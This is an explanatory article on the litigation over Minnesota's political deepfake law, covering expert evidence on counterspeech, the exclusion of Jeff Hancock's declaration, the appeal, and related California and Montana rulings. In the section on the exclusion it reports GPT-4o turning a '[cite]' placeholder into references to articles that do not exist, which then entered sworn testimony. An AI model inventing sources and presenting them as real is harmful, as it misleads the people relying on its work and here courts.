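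That figure makes counterspeech look better than the data justify. The 211 posts had no counterspeech, and a post the laws don't cover is not a success for counterspeech. The court needed the share of *covered* posts that had counterspeech. Nobody can calculate it from these totals, because Ayers checked coverage only for posts without counterspeech. The share would be 91% if the laws covered all 406 posts that had counterspeech, and 72% if they covered only 100 of them.

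His definition of counterspeech was also generous. A post qualified if its author had labelled it or a fact-checker had flagged it, but also if another user had questioned it in the replies, or if Grok called it fake when someone pressed a button for an explanation. Perhaps few viewers read far enough down the replies to see that another user had questioned the post. The announcements Ayers cites for the Grok button date from December 2024, so the button could not have helped anyone decide how to vote in that year's presidential election.

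The same problem affects Ayers's most striking figure, that 99.9% of roughly 372 million views and likes went to posts that had counterspeech or fell outside the laws. If a million people watched a video on Monday and a note disputing it appeared on Tuesday, all one million views would count towards the 99.9%. Ayers showed that somebody usually objects to a known political deepfake, but not how many viewers saw the objection or believed it.

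### Would a ban do better?

Most of this evidence concerns whether counterspeech is imperfect, and it plainly is. A defender of the Minnesota law also needs to show that a ban protects voters in a way that counterspeech cannot. In the invented example, the correction undid 15% of the deception, so a ban by itself would do better only if it kept more than 60,000 of the 400,000 people from being deceived. It might easily do that by deterring a campaign consultant who fears prosecution, but it might achieve almost nothing against an anonymous account run from abroad.

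Speed is a problem for bans too. A candidate who wants a court order against a deepfake must learn about it, find someone to sue and persuade a judge, all while the video keeps spreading. A conviction after the election comes too late to change any votes in it. If deepfakes do their damage before anyone identifies them, as Hancock suggested, a ban helps mainly by discouraging people from posting them. Paragraph 21 does not address how many people a ban would discourage.

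A state can use both a ban and counterspeech. If a ban cut the number of believers from 400,000 to 320,000 and the same correction then changed the minds of 15% of those who remained, 272,000 would still believe the video, compared with 340,000 under counterspeech alone. This is probably the best practical argument for a ban, but it depends entirely on the assumed deterrent effect. The ban would also have to pass the least-restrictive-means test, which California's law failed in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

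Ayers said the case for a ban was unproven, and he also argued that bans are less effective than counterspeech because suppression can draw attention to the forbidden material and reduce trust in institutions. He relied on general research about censorship and persuasion. That research did not test California's laws, the same fault he had found with the three deepfake experiments.

None of the studies he discussed compares a legal ban on deepfakes with counterspeech. The nearest is work by Alvarez on how engagement with Donald Trump's posts changed after Twitter labelled some of them and then banned him in January 2021. Engagement fell after the ban, which Ayers found unsurprising because Trump could no longer post. A platform closing one famous account is also very different from a state threatening unknown posters with jail. A proper comparison would have to follow similar deepfakes with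 and without such a law, and measure what voters still believed on election day.

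## Why did the court exclude the declaration, and what has happened in the case since?

Judge Provinzino excluded Hancock's declaration because of problems with its references, then denied the injunction for reasons that had almost nothing to do with the experts. No court in Minnesota has yet weighed the evidence on whether counterspeech works against deepfakes.

### The three errors

In mid-November 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that they could not find the study behind paragraph 21. Law360 reported that Hancock had cited it as "The Influence of Deepfake Videos on Political Attitudes and Behavior" in the *Journal of Information Technology & Politics*. The reference included a DOI, a permanent link that academic publishers give to articles, but it led to an error page. The lawyers' search, reproduced in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Volokh Conspiracy* (2024), also found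 no trace of the title on Google or Bing and no matching article on Google Scholar. The title also fit the paragraph poorly, because it suggested a study of attitudes and voting, while paragraph 21 was about telling real recordings from fake ones.

Eugene Volokh wrote about the motion on 19 November and found that a second article, cited in paragraph 19, did not exist. By then, Ellison's office had seen the plaintiffs' motion and contacted Hancock. On 27 November it conceded errors in three of the declaration's 15 citations, the two nonexistent articles and a real article listed with the wrong authors.

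### How the invented references got in

Hancock's explanation, which Techdirt quotes at length, runs as follows:

1. He outlined each section in Microsoft Word as bullet points, and in two places he typed "[cite]" to remind himself to add a reference later.
2. He pasted those bullet points into GPT-4o and asked it to draft a short paragraph.
3. GPT-4o treated "[cite]" as part of the request and produced a reference.
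4. He pasted the paragraph back into Word and edited it.
5. The placeholder had disappeared, so nothing reminded him that he still had to add the real source.

Hancock apologised but stood by every claim. Mike Masnick, who runs Techdirt and likes Hancock's research, found the explanation believable but considered such conduct in a sworn statement "completely unacceptable".

The plaintiffs' lawyers challenged Hancock's statement that he had edited the text "extensively". In their brief of 4 December, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute called this "self-refuting", because an expert who had reviewed the declaration carefully would have noticed articles in his own field that he had never heard of. This is a fair point about the references, particularly in paragraph 19, where Hancock had meant to cite his own editorial. It is a weaker argument about the prose, because people can rewrite every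 sentence of a paragraph without looking at the citation at the end.

Hancock's chat history could have shown how much he changed. He said he couldn't remember exactly what he had typed, and the plaintiffs' lawyers pointed out that ChatGPT saves old conversations. They asked Ellison's office to have him preserve the logs, and the office replied that it had passed the request to Hancock's own lawyer. The plaintiffs could not yet use discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other, so they could not check his account.

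They also used his earlier work against him. In February 2023, well before he asked a language model to draft sworn testimony, he had told Stanford's news service that the best models gave accurate information "50% or 70% of the time" and could make things up.

Ellison asked permission to file a corrected declaration. The deadline had passed, so he had to show "excusable neglect", which depends on the harm to the other side, the length of the delay, the reason for it and the good faith of the party asking. He argued that his office had not known about the errors and that the corrections would not change the declaration's substance. The plaintiffs answered that the references were part of the substance, and that Ellison's lawyers could have checked them before filing, as Volokh later did from outside the case. Ellison also told the court that he would not object to losing the original if it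 refused the corrected version, so the dispute was mostly about whether Hancock could submit a correction.

### The objection about method

The plaintiffs also argued that neither Hancock nor West had used any method to reach his conclusion about counterspeech. This objection would have applied even if every reference had been real. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, require expert testimony to be reliable as well as relevant.

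The state replied that the experts did not need one because they were giving the court general background, not applying it to the facts of the case. In its reply of 13 December, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute noted that Ellison's lawyers, four pages later in the same brief, called the sufficiency of counterspeech "a question of fact" on which the experts had given opinions. The plaintiffs were content for the court to use West's declaration as background and objected only to its final paragraph.

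The plaintiffs made the stronger argument here. An expert can explain how people make deepfakes, or how quickly posts spread, without doing a new study. But an expert who claims that counterspeech is insufficient is comparing what voters believe after a correction with some standard of what is good enough, and should at least state that standard and identify the evidence that corrections fall short of it. A careful review of published research could have served as the method.

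### The exclusion order

Judge Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota heard the motions on 17 December and ruled on 10 January 2025. In her order excluding the declaration, she declined to apply the full *Daubert* test because judges decide preliminary injunctions under looser procedures and with less evidence than at trial. She instead assessed each declaration's "competence, personal knowledge and credibility", using *Daubert* as a guide.

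Under the looser test, Provinzino admitted West's declaration to educate the court about general principles. She treated his final paragraph as background too, although part of it applied his views to the case. The plaintiffs had also argued that West contradicted his own 2020 book, in which he and a co-author wrote that regulating misinformation conflicts with the First Amendment. Provinzino found that the plaintiffs had quoted the book selectively. Later in the same paragraph, West and his co-author acknowledge that democracy's need for an informed public "could justify governmental regulation of social media". Provinzino added that an expert's views on such a fast-moving technology could well have changed in four years.

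The judge also rejected the argument that West had offered a legal opinion by discussing the shortcomings of counterspeech, because she treated its effectiveness as a question of fact. Both sides can therefore present evidence about it when the court considers the deepfake statute itself.

Even under the looser test, Provinzino excluded the declaration because Hancock had lost his credibility. She accepted that he was qualified, that he had not cited fake sources on purpose and that his explanation was plausible, but she found that citing them "shatters his credibility with this Court". Signing a declaration under penalty of perjury is supposed to make a witness take particular care, and she was troubled that Hancock had not checked his references with software, as he normally does for his academic articles. Other courts had punished lawyers for citing invented cases, and she saw no reason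 to treat an expert more gently.

The judge did not fault Hancock for using AI in his research or decide whether he was right about deepfakes. She wrote that the false citations remained a problem "even if the propositions are substantively accurate", so the order is not evidence that his claims are false. She did not rule on the objection to the declaration's method because she had already excluded the declaration, and she dismissed as moot the request to file a corrected version.

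Provinzino could have struck only paragraphs 19 and 21, a more proportionate response to a few bad references, but nobody outside Hancock's office could tell how much of the remaining text had come from GPT-4o or how closely he had checked it. The state also lost less than her criticism might suggest, since West's declaration covered much of the same ground. Provinzino accepted that Ellison's office had not known about the fake references, but she reminded its lawyers of their duty to check what they file. She suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified the results.

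### Why the injunction failed anyway

Provinzino denied the preliminary injunction the same day. In a footnote to the *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025), she called the state's expert opinions "largely irrelevant" to the result. They concerned whether the law was constitutional, and she decided the motion without ruling on that question, so admitting Hancock's declaration would almost certainly not have changed the outcome.

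Provinzino first had to decide whether either plaintiff had standing, meaning a real enough stake in the dispute to sue. That depended on whether the law arguably covered what they posted. She found that Kohls lacked standing because he labels his videos as parody and adds a notice that he has edited or generated the sound or images. She concluded that no reasonable person would take such a video for a real recording, so it isn't a deepfake under the statute.

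Franson had standing because she had reposted the Harris video without a label. Ellison's lawyers argued that even unlabelled, the video was too implausible to fool a reasonable person. That was hard to reconcile with the warnings of the state's own experts that people struggle to disbelieve deepfakes. Provinzino countered the argument by citing West's evidence that deepfakes are realistic enough that users often can't tell whether they are real, and noted that Governor Newsom and Senator Amy Klobuchar had considered the video realistic.

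In the same passage, Provinzino wrote that implausible speech "may become significantly more persuasive when presented in a deepfake", which is close to what Hancock had sworn in paragraph 19. But she was deciding only whether the law *arguably* covered Franson's post, and she had no comparison of video with text to consider, so her sentence should not be read as a finding that Hancock was right.

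Franson then lost because she had waited too long. A plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show that she will suffer irreparable harm without one, and a long delay suggests that the harm is not urgent. Franson filed her motion more than 16 months after the governor signed the law. She said she had not realised how broad it was until July 2024, which was hard to accept from a legislator who had voted for it. Her lawyer suggested that there had been no elections in 2023, but Minnesota had held state and local ones. Provinzino added that Franson had partly caused the harm herself by voting for the bill. Kohls had acted much faster against a similar law in California, asking for an injunction on the day the governor signed it.

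### The appeal

Kohls and Franson appealed, and the Eighth Circuit affirmed the ruling on 9 February 2026. Kohls now argued that he also posted videos without parody labels, but he had given the trial court no evidence of any. He also argued that the law would discourage other people from sharing his work. Chief Judge Colloton wrote in the court's opinion that users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times, and that Kohls had not shown that the law had deterred anyone or cost him income.

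Franson's lawyers relied on a Supreme Court statement that losing First Amendment freedoms, even briefly, is irreparable harm. Colloton replied that the Supreme Court also expects reasonable diligence from people who seek preliminary injunctions, including in First Amendment cases. The plaintiffs also wanted guidance on the constitutional question, but he wrote that the court "does not sit to dispense guidance" on matters it need not decide. The case could probably have moved towards a final ruling during the year spent on the appeal, but both sides had agreed to pause it.

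In March, the plaintiffs asked the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" was in the title of Kohls's video and not in the video itself. It argued that the statute depends on how realistic the video is and has no exception for accompanying labels. The objection is sensible because a title is easily lost when someone copies a video to another site, as happened when Musk posted this one. But the panel's reading makes the law less threatening to satirists, who can protect themselves with a clear label.

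The appeals court denied rehearing. The trial court is holding the case for possible coordination with a similar challenge by X Corp., according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's case page. Franson's delay does not necessarily prevent her from winning a permanent injunction, because different considerations apply to that request. Kohls can still offer new evidence of standing.

### X Corp.'s challenge

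X sued Ellison in 2025, arguing that the Minnesota law violates the First and Fourteenth Amendments. It also argued that Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post, overrides the state law. According to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025), the court paused the constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal was over and let the Section 230 claim proceed.

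Provinzino dismissed the Section 230 claim in December 2025, again for lack of standing. X had not shown that it ever spread deepfakes with the intent that the statute requires. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that X's lawyer conceded this at the hearing. X had said that it largely leaves deepfakes to users, who can correct them through Community Notes and replies. That description may help X argue that counterspeech works, but it also made X seem to have no intent of its own.

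X then amended its complaint. As of September 2026, Ellison was asking the court to dismiss the new version, arguing that X still had not shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. If he succeeds, Franson may be the only plaintiff left with standing to have the law struck down.

### Rulings in California and Montana

In California, Judge John Mendez went further and struck down two of the state's deepfake laws in August 2025. *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports the ruling on the first, AB 2655, which applied to platforms. The second, AB 2839, is the better comparison with Minnesota's law because it applied to people who distribute deepfakes.

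Mendez ruled on AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta* on 29 August. He applied strict scrutiny and accepted that California had a compelling interest in regulating political deepfakes to protect free and fair elections. The law failed because it was not the least restrictive means, and he also found it unconstitutionally vague. California had compared the law with long-accepted limits on defamation and fraud. Mendez answered that the law covered content merely likely to cause harm, while fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed as a result.

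Some of this reasoning would carry over to Minnesota, whose law doesn't require proof that anyone believed the deepfake either. Mendez's objection that California punished fakes that could hurt a candidate but not those that could help one fits less well, because Minnesota's law covers any deepfake that someone spreads to influence an election, including a flattering one. On the other hand, Minnesota threatens offenders with jail, while AB 2839 let people who received the material sue for damages. In any case, the ruling does not bind Provinzino.

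The California result is encouraging for people who favour counterspeech, but the holding on least restrictive means does not by itself show that counterspeech works. A law can fail that test because denials and fact-checks would protect voters well enough, or because a narrower ban would do so.

Courts have also objected to mandatory labels, a milder measure than a ban. Mendez first blocked AB 2839 in October 2024 partly because it probably compelled speech unlawfully. In September 2026 a judge restricted enforcement of a Montana law that required disclosures on deepfake campaign material (Ambarian, 2026, *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*). A disclosure rule leaves the deepfake in circulation and adds information to it, so the Montana dispute does not directly test whether counterspeech can replace a ban.
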